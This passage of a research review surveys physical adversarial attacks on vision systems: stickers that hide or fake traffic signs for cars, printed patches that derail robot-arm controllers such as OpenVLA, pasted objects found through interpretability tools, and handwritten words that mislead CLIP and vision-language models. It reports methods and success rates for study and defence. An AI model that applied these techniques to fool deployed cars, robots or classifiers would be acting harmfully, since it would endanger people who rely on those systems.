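A hiding attack on such a car has to work all the way along the approach, because one detection is enough to store the sign. For an appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that isn't there, one success is enough. Suppose that the approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and that an attack works in each stretch with probability f. The success rates for the whole approach are then:

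hiding: f^m

appearing: 1 − (1 − f)^m

With five stretches and f at 0.5, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%. Averaging over frames, as earlier studies did, would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula, with a separate f for each distance, to attacks on detectors they had full access to. The stop-sign stickers hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but their estimated success rate over a whole approach was only 6.6%. They worked in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, where the detector would have had many chances to find the sign. For another of the three attacks, the corresponding figures were 87.1% and 45.1%. The appearing attack from the same paper reached 87.6%, and 64.2% when transferred to other detectors.

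These estimates depend heavily on how quickly a car can store a sign. At 30 mph, a car covers a 30-metre approach in about 2.2 seconds. If storing takes one second, an attack with a 0.9 chance of working in each one-second stretch hides the sign on 79% of approaches. If storing takes 0.05 seconds, an attack with the same chance in each 0.05-second stretch hides it on less than 1%. Wang and colleagues knew only that one second was enough, so they averaged over values from 0.05 to 1. The formula also treats the stretches as independent, but neighbouring frames look almost the same, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. The true rates for hiding attacks are therefore probably higher than the formula gives.

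Memory also can't explain all the attacks' failures on real cars. The car without lasting memory resisted all six versions of the attacks tested on it, while the car that was fooled twice had lasting memory. A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that the patches did not transfer to the cars' unknown detectors.

Other tests on commercial systems have been more successful. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers tested an appearing attack on two commercial systems, with ten passes per scenario. A false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" warning appeared on the car's display in 97% of passes. This fits the prediction that appearing attacks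 are easier, although the patches were also made differently.

### Patches that disturb a robot's movements

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bread in the basket", and produces robot movements. OpenVLA, the open model that most of these studies attack, outputs seven numbers at each step, which control the position, rotation and grip of a robot's hand. A patch in the camera's view can distort the output at every step, and the errors accumulate as the arm moves.

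*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) presents patches optimised to push these numbers as far as possible from their correct values. In simulation, the strongest patches made OpenVLA fail every task. It failed 23.5% of tasks without a patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. On a real robot arm, the attack succeeded in just over 43% of 100 trials.

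Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, wanted a single patch that would also work on models the attacker had never seen. They optimised it on OpenVLA alone. The main term of the optimisation pushes the model's image features as far as possible from their values in the clean image, rather than aiming for a particular wrong movement. A second term draws the model's attention towards the patch for the most influential words of the instruction. A third makes the patch's features resemble those of phrases such as "pick up" or "left", and differ from those of the actual instruction. Before each round of updates, the procedure adds faint noise that weakens the patch, so that it is optimised under harder conditions.

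Lu and colleagues expected this to transfer because different models represent images in similar ways. They found that a single linear map from OpenVLA's features accounted for about 65% of the variation in another model's features. A patch that causes a large shift in one model's features should therefore usually shift the other's too.

They tested the patch, which covered 5% of the image, in the LIBERO simulator, with 400 runs for each figure below. A run counts as a failure if the robot does not complete its task.

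| Attacked model | Failures without patch | With patch made from simulated footage | With patch made from real footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w, one model trained on all tasks | 1.75% | 94.25% | 59.75% |
| OpenVLA-oft, four models trained on separate groups of tasks | 3% | 56.5% | 38.5% |
| π0, a model with a different design and training data | 8% | 14% | 16.5% |

For the last column, which they call the "physical" setting, Lu and colleagues used real footage to make the patch but tested it on simulated robots.

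The patch transferred well only to the two OpenVLA-oft versions, which are retrained forms of OpenVLA, the model it was made on. On π0, it raised the failure rate by 6 to 8.5 percentage points. That is not far above the 4.8 points that a patch of random noise added on OpenVLA, and without a noise test on π0, it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from the patch's pattern.

The shift in image features contributed most to the attack. When Lu and colleagues removed that term, the failure rate of OpenVLA-oft with the real-footage patch fell from 38.5% to 14.25%. Removing the attention term or the phrase term lowered it by only one or two percentage points, which could be chance in 400 runs. Patch size had a much larger effect, with failures rising from 20.25% of runs when the patch covered 3% of the image to 79.25% when it covered 10%.

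On a real robot, Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times each with the patch in view, and all nine runs failed. They describe this test as qualitative, and nine runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. A patch that caused failure in 72% of runs would still produce nine failures in nine runs about 5% of the time.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) offers clearer evidence that a printed patch causes the wrong movement. When the researchers put the patch in view of a Franka arm that was moving a slice of bread, the arm went to the attacker's chosen position and stayed still. It resumed the task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch, 39.5% with an ordinary patch used as a control, and 100% with a patch optimised on OpenVLA itself. In black-box tests, the optimised patches succeeded 86.0%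 of the time in simulation and 79.3% in the physical setting.

Newer work extends these attacks to world action models, a related type of robot controller. In *PASA-KV* (2026), a real robot arm failed all ten trials on each of three tasks when the strongest patch was at a fixed place in its head camera's view. Without a patch, it had sometimes completed each task. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a patch placed near the objects in a task. The patch targets the last internal layer before the model outputs a movement, whereas Lu and colleagues disturb features much closer to the image.

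An attacker may not need to see the whole task in advance. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch on only the first frames of a run and left it unchanged for the rest. With 40 frames, the attack succeeded in 72% to 90% of simulated runs, depending on the group of tasks. With ten frames, it succeeded in 33% to 83%.

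### What is lost between the image file and the camera

Moving a patch from the computer to the physical world changes several things at once, and few studies separate their effects. Wei and colleagues note that attackers usually vary size, rotation and brightness during optimisation without measuring how much each contributes.

Printing changes a patch's colours, which can weaken the attack. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patches inserted digitally lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, but the same patches lowered it only to 0.90 when printed, less than a quarter of the digital effect. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed between the digital and the printed patch, but that figure counts differences of any size, so it doesn't show how much the colours changed. *We Can Always Catch You*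 (2021) measured the size of the change and found that printed patches were darker by an average of 30 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. When the researchers darkened and slightly blurred the patch during optimisation, a patch that had failed in print began to work.

*TRAP* (2026) describes a more exact correction, in which a small network learns from a photographed colour chart how each colour will look after printing. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), which studied patches seen from almost directly above, found that the limited set of colours its printer could produce was favourable for the attack.

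Photographing a printed patch may weaken it more than printing it does. For *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), researchers put paper patches on printed pictures of people and photographed them. The attacks weakened even though the prints were faithful, so the researchers attributed the loss mainly to the camera's processing, the limited number of pixels and image compression. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) also suggests that colour is not the whole explanation, because a simple digital imitation of the printed patches performed about as well as the originals in the same positions, unlike the real prints.

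The effect of distance and angle varies from patch to patch. The graffiti-shaped stickers failed to produce the target label from five of the 15 positions, all within 10 feet of the sign. A sticker that Eykholt and colleagues made to get a microwave classified as a "phone" worked from nine of ten positions and failed from the other, at 15 feet.

An attack on a robot also works better when more of the robot's cameras can see it. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an adversarial object lowered the success rate by 14.3% to 18.6% when one camera could see it and by 31.2% to 39.9% when three could. The wrist cameras were more vulnerable than the one above the scene, probably because they provide more of the detail the task requires.

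Lighting is the least well measured of these causes. Eykholt and colleagues did not control it, and Wang, Xie and colleagues kept it between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, so neither study shows what happens at dusk or in rain. *End-to-End* found that pixel values varied considerably over short intervals even in controlled conditions.

Some apparent drops in attack success from simulation to physical tests may not be real. In the aerial study, the attack succeeded 12.1% of the time in simulation, and the physical test was too small to establish more than an upper limit of 13.3%, so there may have been no drop. The study also found that much of the apparent success against detectors would have come from any object of similar size in the scene, and it recommends comparing every patch with a plain one of the same size.

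Repeated frames can help or hurt the attacker. A car that remembers signs needs only one good view to defeat a hiding attack, but a robot acts on each new view, and its mistakes add up. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeated patches on a simulated robot while testing a defence that dampens a patch's trace inside the model. Without the defence, π0.5, a successor to π0, completed 54.4% of its tasks with no patch, 46.8% when a patch appeared three times during the task, and 26.0% when it appeared ten times.

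## A baseball on a grey whale: patches designed from a map of the network's features

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) designed image attacks from a map they drew of the features inside one classifier. An attacker who optimises a sticker doesn't need to know which features it exploits, but they looked for features that seemed out of place and pasted matching photographs into other pictures. They found that adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale can make the classifier label it a great white shark.

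### Building the atlas

The classifier was InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet contest. At any position in a layer, the activations of all the feature maps form an activation vector, which may be 512 numbers long. Carter and colleagues mapped these vectors rather than single neurons because the network rarely uses a neuron on its own. They compare neurons to letters, which are less useful than words for understanding English.

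They built an atlas of one layer in four steps:

1. Run one million randomly chosen ImageNet training images through the network, and record the activation vector at one random position in each image, avoiding the edges.
2. Arrange the million vectors on a flat page with UMAP, an algorithm that puts similar vectors close together.
3. Draw a grid over the page and average the vectors in each cell.
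4. For each average, synthesise an image that makes the network produce a similar vector.

The last step is feature visualisation, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe as generating examples to find out what a network, or part of one, responds to. It works much like an attack, except that the procedure adjusts the pixels to match a chosen activation vector v instead of raising the probability of a class. If h is the vector that the current picture produces, the usual score to maximise is the dot product h · v, which multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. Carter and colleagues preferred this score:

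(h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ · ‖v‖)^n

Here ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The formula multiplies the dot product by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so pictures that activate the neurons in the right proportions score higher.

For example, suppose a layer has only two neurons and v is (3, 4). One picture produces (6, 8), which has exactly the proportions of v, and another produces (0, 15), which leaves the first neuron inactive. Their dot products with v are 50 and 60, so the second picture gets the higher score under the usual method. With n = 1, the new scores are 50 and 48, so the first picture scores higher.

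The finished atlas is a large sheet of small synthetic pictures. In a middle layer, one area shows fur, eyes and noses, another shows lakes and beaches, and others show text, people and fruit. Earlier layers contain mostly textures and simple patterns, while the last layer contains features close to whole classes. For example, a middle layer has separate features for sand and water, which both support the class "sandbar", and the last layer has a single feature that combines them.

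### Finding what separates two classes

To work out which classes a feature supports, Carter and colleagues used attribution, following a method from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018). The attribution of an activation vector h to a class c is:

h · ∇ₕz(c)

where z(c) is the logit of the class and ∇ₕz(c) is its gradient with respect to h. In other words, each neuron's activation is multiplied by the slope of the logit with respect to that neuron, and the attribution is the sum.

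Suppose a row of windows produces a vector with three activations, 4, 2 and 1. Attribution to a class is the sum of each activation multiplied by its slope for that class. If the slopes for "fireboat" are 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, the attribution to "fireboat" is 2.0 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 2.0. If the slopes for "streetcar" are 0.7, −0.2 and 0.1, the attribution to "streetcar" is 2.8 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.5. Carter and colleagues found that windows in a middle layer strongly supported "fireboat" but supported "streetcar" even more. The water behind the fireboat and the buildings behind the streetcar distinguish the two classes better than the windows do.

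This calculation is straightforward in the last layer before the logits, because each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. In earlier layers it is only an approximation, because a neuron's effect depends on how later layers process its output.

An atlas covering all 1,000 classes is too crowded to help much with designing an attack, so Carter and colleagues compared two classes at a time. They kept only the vectors with a large attribution and placed each one from left to right according to the difference between its attributions to the two classes. Features that support both classes about equally appear in the middle, and those that strongly favour one appear towards the sides. A second layout algorithm, t-SNE, placed similar vectors at similar heights.

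If Carter and colleagues had kept a vector in a class's atlas only when it supported that class more than any other class, the shark's atlas would have lost the baseball feature, because that feature supports "baseball" most.

### Three ordinary photographs

In each of three comparisons, Carter and colleagues found a feature that looked wrong for its class. They then pasted a picture resembling that feature into a photograph of the source class.

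| Source class and target class | Odd feature on the target's side | Another class it strongly supports | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| snorkel → scuba diver | something round, shiny and metallic | steam locomotive | looks like an air tank |
| grey whale → great white shark | red stitching on white | baseball | looks like a shark's teeth and gums |
| frying pan → wok | noodles | carbonara | woks often appear with noodles |

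The locomotive and the baseball exploit what Carter and colleagues call "multi-use" features, which the network uses for two unrelated things that look alike in some respect. This may reduce the network's accuracy on its own 1,000 classes very little, because baseballs rarely appear in photographs of the sea. The rest of the scene normally shows which of the two things is present, but not when someone pastes a baseball into a photograph of a whale.

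The noodles work differently, because the network doesn't have to misidentify them. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans. If so, noodles are useful evidence for a wok in that dataset, even though a frying pan can hold them too. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, written by two members of the same team, compares this to problems of fairness and bias, where a model may also rely on something that accompanies the correct answer but doesn't determine it.

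The two kinds of error probably need different remedies. More training photographs of noodles in frying pans should weaken the link between noodles and woks. Balancing the photographs of sharks would not obviously fix the baseball error, since that error supposedly comes from a visual resemblance rather than from how people tend to take pictures.

These explanations are less certain than the attacks themselves. Carter and colleagues do not report counting the noodles in the training photographs. Pasting in a baseball shows that it makes "great white shark" more likely, but does not test whether the feature responds to sharks' mouths. Covering the mouths in photographs of sharks and measuring how much the feature's activation falls would test this.

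Olah, one of the team, said in WIRED's *Shark or Baseball?* (2019) that people who interpret networks often worry that "maybe you're fooling yourself". A synthetic picture with white and red curves can look like a jaw or a ball, depending on what the viewer expects. Pasting in a real object guards against this, because the person's prediction of how the network will respond can turn out to be wrong.

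### Why a small ball gives "shark" and a large one "baseball"

When Carter and colleagues added a small baseball to the whale photograph, the network's top answer became "great white shark". As they enlarged the ball, the answer changed to "baseball". The shark answer seems odd at first, because the feature supports "baseball" more strongly than "great white shark" at every size.

The averaging example used for the toaster sticker can explain it. Divide the picture into 49 cells and suppose that each cell of the original photograph, which is mostly water, supplies evidence of 5 for "grey whale", 4 for "great white shark" and 0 for "baseball". A cell covered by the ball supplies 0, 7 and 15. If the ball covers k cells, the scores are:

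- grey whale: 5(49 − k)/49
- great white shark: (4(49 − k) + 7k)/49
- baseball: 15k/49

| Cells covered | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 0 | grey whale |
| 4 | 4.59 | 4.24 | 1.22 | grey whale |
| 9 | 4.08 | 4.55 | 2.76 | great white shark |
| 25 | 2.45 | 5.53 | 7.65 | baseball |

The sea adds to the scores of both "grey whale" and "great white shark", so a few cells of stitching are enough to raise the shark's score above the whale's. "Baseball" starts from zero, but each extra cell adds far more to its score than to the shark's, so it eventually wins. With these invented numbers, "great white shark" has the highest score when the ball covers between 7 and 16 cells.

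The example also suggests why an ordinary photograph can succeed here when Brown and colleagues' picture of a toaster did much worse than their optimised sticker. The baseball only has to close the gap between two similar classes, whereas the toaster picture had to overcome the whole score of an unrelated class. Summed over the 49 cells, the gap here is 49 × (5 − 4) = 49. Each covered cell closes it by 8, so 7 cells are enough. If the shark started at 1 instead of 4, the gap would be 196 and each covered cell would close it by 11, so the ball would need to cover 18 cells. "Baseball" would already have the highest score by then, so no size of ball would produce "great white shark".

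A patch like this therefore works only if the source class is already close to the target and the patch is large enough to change the classification, but not so large that the model labels the image as the pasted object. The noodles also lay nearer the middle of the comparison, which means that they supported "wok" only slightly more than "frying pan", and in the demonstration they were less effective at lowering the score of the original class.

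### How often the photographs worked

Carter and colleagues then tested ten patches for each pair of classes, including the one they had already demonstrated. They pasted each patch into 1,000 ImageNet training images of the source class and counted how often the top answer changed to the target class. It changed in about two images out of five, and in about one out of two when they chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each image.

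Choosing the corner improved the success rate only slightly. If the patch had an independent 40% chance of working in each corner, at least one of the four would work on 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, of the images. The actual rate was about 50%, even with the size chosen too, so if the patch fails in one corner of an image, it usually fails in the others. This is what one would expect if the network mostly averages over positions and success depends mainly on how close the network already was to classifying the whale as a shark. Kimhi and colleagues' optimised patch gained much more from the choice of position, but they tried far more positions, many of them presumably over the object itself, and counted any wrong answer as a success.

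Success rates also varied widely between patches. According to OpenAI, noodles fooled the model 45% of the time, and some of the patches based on multi-use features succeeded up to 93% of the time. Others must have worked much less often, since the overall rate was only 40% or 50%.

As a control, Carter and colleagues pasted in patches of random noise to check that the photographs were not just hiding the evidence for the original class. Noise is reasonable for that purpose, but it contains no object. Pasting in a tennis ball or an orange would have tested more strictly whether the red stitching matters or whether any small round object would have the same effect.

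They consider optimised patches far more effective and more reliable than their own. Olah also told WIRED that saboteurs were unlikely to use the method, because easier and subtler attacks exist.

Carter and colleagues tested only InceptionV1, and they chose the class pairs because something in the comparison looked odd. Many other comparisons reveal no usable patch, and many of the odd-looking features have little or no effect when someone pastes in a matching picture. The figure of two in five comes from a few promising cases, so it doesn't estimate how often a person could design a patch for two random classes. Carter and colleagues expected a more systematic search to do better, and other researchers later automated these attacks.

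The atlas also limits what a person can find. It contains only activations that ordinary photographs produce, so it cannot show the extreme combinations that make an optimised patch strong. Averaging the vectors in each cell or choosing an unsuitable grid size can hide a feature. Atlases of two slightly different models are also hard to compare, because similar features can appear in different places. A person therefore can't easily use them to check whether a second network has the same weakness.

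### Logical descriptions of single neurons

Viewers of an atlas must decide for themselves what each synthetic picture shows. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) instead described neurons with logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, using photographs in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of 1,105 concepts.

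For each neuron, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They then looked for the formula whose pixels best matched those places, measured by intersection over union:

IoU = pixels in both / pixels in either

Suppose a neuron is highly active on 100 pixels, water covers 300, and 60 pixels are in both. The IoU is 60/(100 + 300 − 60), or 0.18. If water that is not blue covers only 120 pixels and 55 of them are in both, the IoU rises to 55/165, or 0.33, so the longer formula describes the neuron better. There are too many formulas to try them all, so the search starts with single concepts, keeps the ten best, extends each with AND, OR or NOT and another concept, and repeats.

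Allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. One neuron that had looked like a bullring detector turned out to respond to sports fields in general, except football fields. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

A neuron in this layer feeds directly into the class scores, so its weight for a class shows how strongly it supports that class. To design an attack, a person finds a neuron with a large weight and a surprising formula, then adds or removes something the formula mentions. Mu and Andreas made four examples:

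- An igloo pasted into a corridor changed the answer to "clean room". A neuron that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos.
- A cradle in a street produced "fire escape". The formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the three seem to share vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label.
- Washing machines on a forest path produced "viaduct".
- Colouring the water of a swimming hole blue produced "grotto", because a neuron that supports "swimming hole" responds to water that is not blue.

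The last example changes a colour and adds no object, so it isn't a patch, but it also worked on several other networks trained on the same scenes, while the igloo didn't. Mu and Andreas took this as a sign that the blue water reflects a bias in the training photographs, while the igloo exploits a quirk of one network. Testing a second network helps tell the two apart, but it isn't conclusive, because two networks could also share an error when the objects really do look alike, as stitching and teeth may.

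They illustrated each example with a single photograph and gave no success rate. For the three pasted objects, they also varied the size and position. The igloo was quite reliable unless it was very small, and the cradle was less reliable. The washing machines sometimes produced a different wrong answer, such as "aqueduct".

The formulas are also far from complete descriptions. Their average IoU is only 0.099, so the places where a neuron is active mostly don't overlap with the pixels its formula picks out. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) points out that the formulas cover only the highest activations. A pasted object that activates a neuron moderately could still change the network's answer, and the formula wouldn't show this.

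### Descriptions in plain language

Logical formulas can use only the concepts that someone has labelled in advance. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removed this restriction with MILAN, a system that describes each neuron in ordinary words. It takes the 15 images that activate the neuron most, along with the regions responsible, and looks for the description d with the highest score:

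log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would give the description d for the regions E, and p(d) is the probability that a person would give it regardless of the neuron. Hernandez and colleagues estimated both from 60,000 human descriptions of about 20,000 neurons, and set λ to 0.2. The second term penalises vague descriptions. Suppose p(d | E) is 0.010 for "objects" and 0.008 for "dog noses", while p(d) is 0.010 for "objects" and 0.0001 for "dog noses". Their scores are −3.68 and −2.99, so "dog noses" is chosen even though people are slightly more likely to write "objects" for these regions.

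Such descriptions are a quick way to look for features that serve two purposes. Hernandez and colleagues searched for neurons whose descriptions contained words with very different meanings, such as "dog faces and cupcakes". One neuron in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet responded to both animals and vehicles, and strongly influenced the scores for "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". They chose three ImageNet photographs without animals or vehicles and pasted in objects that the neuron responds to. When they added a half-track, a military vehicle with wheels in front and tracks behind, the network's answer changed to "amphibian".

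The label in this attack is for a vehicle. Hernandez and colleagues read it as an animal, which would make the attack similar to the one with the baseball and the shark. But the label's full name in ImageNet's list of classes is "amphibian, amphibious vehicle", and it appears between the steam locomotive and the ambulance. Frogs, newts and salamanders have their own classes. The network therefore confused one vehicle with another, and the pasted object was also a vehicle. The neuron may still mix animals and vehicles, since it also supports "hermit crab", but this attack is not evidence that it does.

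The automatic descriptions can also mislead a designer. People described one neuron as responding to yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects, while MILAN's description was "noodle dishes". A designer who trusted that description might paste in noodles, see no effect, and wrongly conclude that the neuron had no influence on the answer.

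## An apple labelled "iPod": attacks that need only handwriting

Pasting a baseball or an igloo into a picture works only if the network confuses that object with something else. With CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, writing the name of the target class can be enough. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues put handwritten labels on everyday objects, and CLIP classified an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod with near certainty. They remark that a six-year-old could carry out this typographic attack, which needs no access to the model.

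### How CLIP compares an image with captions

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on pictures and captions from the internet so that a picture's list would have a high cosine similarity to the list for its own caption and a low one to the lists for other captions. Cosine similarity, which also appeared in the formula for the activation atlas, is the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as vectors.

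To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of an apple". CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and each caption's embedding, multiplies each result by a constant and applies softmax across the captions. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no further training on the classes.

Suppose the constant is 100, and a photograph of a labelled apple has a cosine of 0.25 with "a photo of an apple" and 0.29 with "a photo of an iPod". The logits are 25 and 29, so "iPod" gets a probability of 98% even though the cosines differ by only 0.04.

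Captions on the internet often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the name of a shop or product, so reading presumably helps CLIP match captions to pictures. Nothing in this training penalises it for reading. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read.

### Neurons for a thing and its name

Goh's team, which included three of the activation atlas researchers, studied CLIP's image encoder one neuron at a time. They used feature visualisation, the photographs that activated each neuron most, and English words drawn as images. One neuron responded to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of the character and the written word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The team called these neurons multimodal. By contrast, a person-detecting neuron in InceptionV1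 responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

The attack works because of how a classifier uses these neurons. A linear probe is a classifier trained on top of the finished encoder, and it computes each class score as a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Goh and colleagues built one that used only three neurons per class on average, and the correct class was still among its top five answers 56.4% of the time. A class's score can therefore depend heavily on a single neuron, and anything that activates that neuron will raise the score.

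OpenAI gives the example of a "finance" neuron, which responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog activates the neuron, and the model then labels the photograph "piggy bank".

While studying the neurons, Goh and colleagues also found no case of CLIP linking a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning, so an attacker who wrote "iPod" in Arabic or Chinese characters would probably have failed with these models.

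### Eight copies of a word

To measure how often such attacks work, Goh and colleagues wrote each text at the same eight positions on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. An attack counted as a success only if it changed the model's top answer from another class to the target class. Before the attack, the model classified 74.2% of the images correctly. The results below are for linear probes.

| Target class | Text | How they found the text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
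|---|---|---|---|---|
| waste container | trash | reading neurons | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| great white shark | shark | trying class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | reading neurons | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| piggy bank | $$$ | reading neurons | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most successful attack had a 97% success rate and changed about 7% of the pixels. Goh and colleagues consider this competitive with the toaster sticker, though the two were tested on different models. The areas they cover are not quite comparable, because the 7% counts only changed pixels, while the eight words are spread over much more of the picture.

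Only some of these attacks depended on understanding the neurons. Goh and colleagues found "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library" by searching all the ImageNet class names by computer and keeping short ones that worked. Anyone who knew that CLIP could read might have done the same. The team found the other three texts by looking through neurons for text that activated them. "Trash" is nearly a synonym for its target, but "meow" and "$$$" are only associated with theirs, so they are better evidence that studying the neurons revealed something a person would not have guessed. They are also the two least effective attacks in the table. The figures don't estimate how well an average word would work, because the team was looking for effective ones.

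Stanislav Fort tested whether text could also help CLIP, in work summarised by the Alignment Newsletter. Fort added a label with the correct class name to every test image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Imperceptible pixel changes could still make CLIP misclassify a labelled image, but adding a fresh copy of the label restored the correct answer.

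### Is the fault in the question?

Rohin Shah, who writes the newsletter, objected to the suggestion that CLIP was making an elementary mistake. The picture shows an apple with a piece of paper labelled "iPod", but CLIP had to complete a caption with a single ImageNet class, so it might have recognised both objects without being able to name both. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that better captions had already solved the problem, and Shah concluded from the examples Branwen linked that CLIP does recognise the apple and the paper.

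The earlier calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the user adds a third caption, "an apple with a label saying iPod", whose cosine with the picture is 0.33. The logits are now 25, 29 and 33, and the new caption gets 98% of the probability, even though the image encoder's output hasn't changed.

There is good evidence that this output describes both the object and the word. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) put misleading words on ImageNet pictures and trained two linear probes at every layer of several CLIP encoders, one to identify the object and the other to identify the word. By the last layer, the word probe was more than 99% accurate, but the object probe had also improved gradually through the network, so the word had not simply erased the information about the object.

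But the errors can still do harm, because a user has to anticipate the attack to add the right caption. Covering every pairing of 1,000 objects with 1,000 words would take a million captions. The objection also applies better to the handwritten demonstrations than to the rates in the table above, which come from a linear probe that has no captions to reword.

Researchers have since measured how much a better question helps. Defense-Prefix, a method from 2023, learns an artificial word that goes in front of every class name. It changes only the captions, so any improvement must come from the question. Hufe and colleagues tested it with a mid-sized CLIP model on three collections of photographs of objects with misleading labels.

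| Collection | Photographs | Accuracy with ordinary captions | With Defense-Prefix | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 54.4% | 62.2% | 17% |
| Disentangling | 180 | 50.6% | 82.8% | 65% |
| PAINT | 110 | 61.8% | 71.8% | 26% |

Newer vision-language models answer questions about a picture in words, so researchers can test them more directly. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) asked four such models to look for suspicious text or logos before asking the real question. This corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors the text had caused, and turned 2% to 13% of the correct answers into wrong ones.

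Shah was right that "CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod" claims too much. But in most of these tests, most of the errors remained even with a better question. Another wording might remove more of them, so the figures are a lower limit on how many errors the question can explain.

### Sticky notes and newer models

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest collection of real photographs for testing these attacks. Nine people wrote English words on sticky notes by hand and used their own phones to photograph each note next to an unrelated everyday object. The 1,162 pictures contain 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, including some that matter for driving, such as "no left turn". Each picture has two edited copies, one with the note blank and one with the same word in a computer font.

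*SCAM* gave every model two options, the object and the written word. CLIP-type models compared the picture with captions for both. The vision-language models had to answer "What entity is depicted in the image?" by choosing (a) or (b), with the options in random order (*SCAM*, journal version, 2026).

| Model | Errors with a blank note | Errors with a handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336, from OpenAI | 0.8% | 66.2% |
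| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 0.9% | 48.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion | 2.5% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 2.6% | 18.3% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 1.0% | 15.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.8% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.5% | 3.2% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of 66% means the model usually labelled the image by the written word instead of the object. The test is harsh on the model in one respect, because it allows only two answers and one of them is always the attacker's word.

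Every LLaVA model in the test uses the OpenAI encoder in the first row. When that encoder's output was compared with captions, the answer was wrong for two photographs in three, but the largest LLaVA model was wrong for fewer than one in six. The encoder's output must therefore contain enough information for a better language model to identify the object. That information may be in the output for each tile of the picture, which LLaVA receives, whereas the comparison with captions uses only a summary of the whole picture. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA did no better than the 7-billion one, and a Llama model with 90 billion parameters was wrong 29% of the time.

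Accuracy on the handwritten notes also depended on the training data, ranging from 68% to 92% across models with the same design. Training on one unfiltered collection gave 89%, but this fell to 71% after its makers used OpenAI's CLIP to keep the pictures that best matched their captions. A likely reason is that this filter favours pictures with the caption written in them.

Across 99 CLIP-type models, the handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and the computer-font copies by 36. Writing the words by hand and photographing them therefore weakened the attack, but by far less than in one of the earlier tests, where a pixel-level patch lost three-quarters of its effect when printed. A word keeps its meaning when the colours or the angle change. For the vision-language models, the handwritten words worked about as well as the digital ones.

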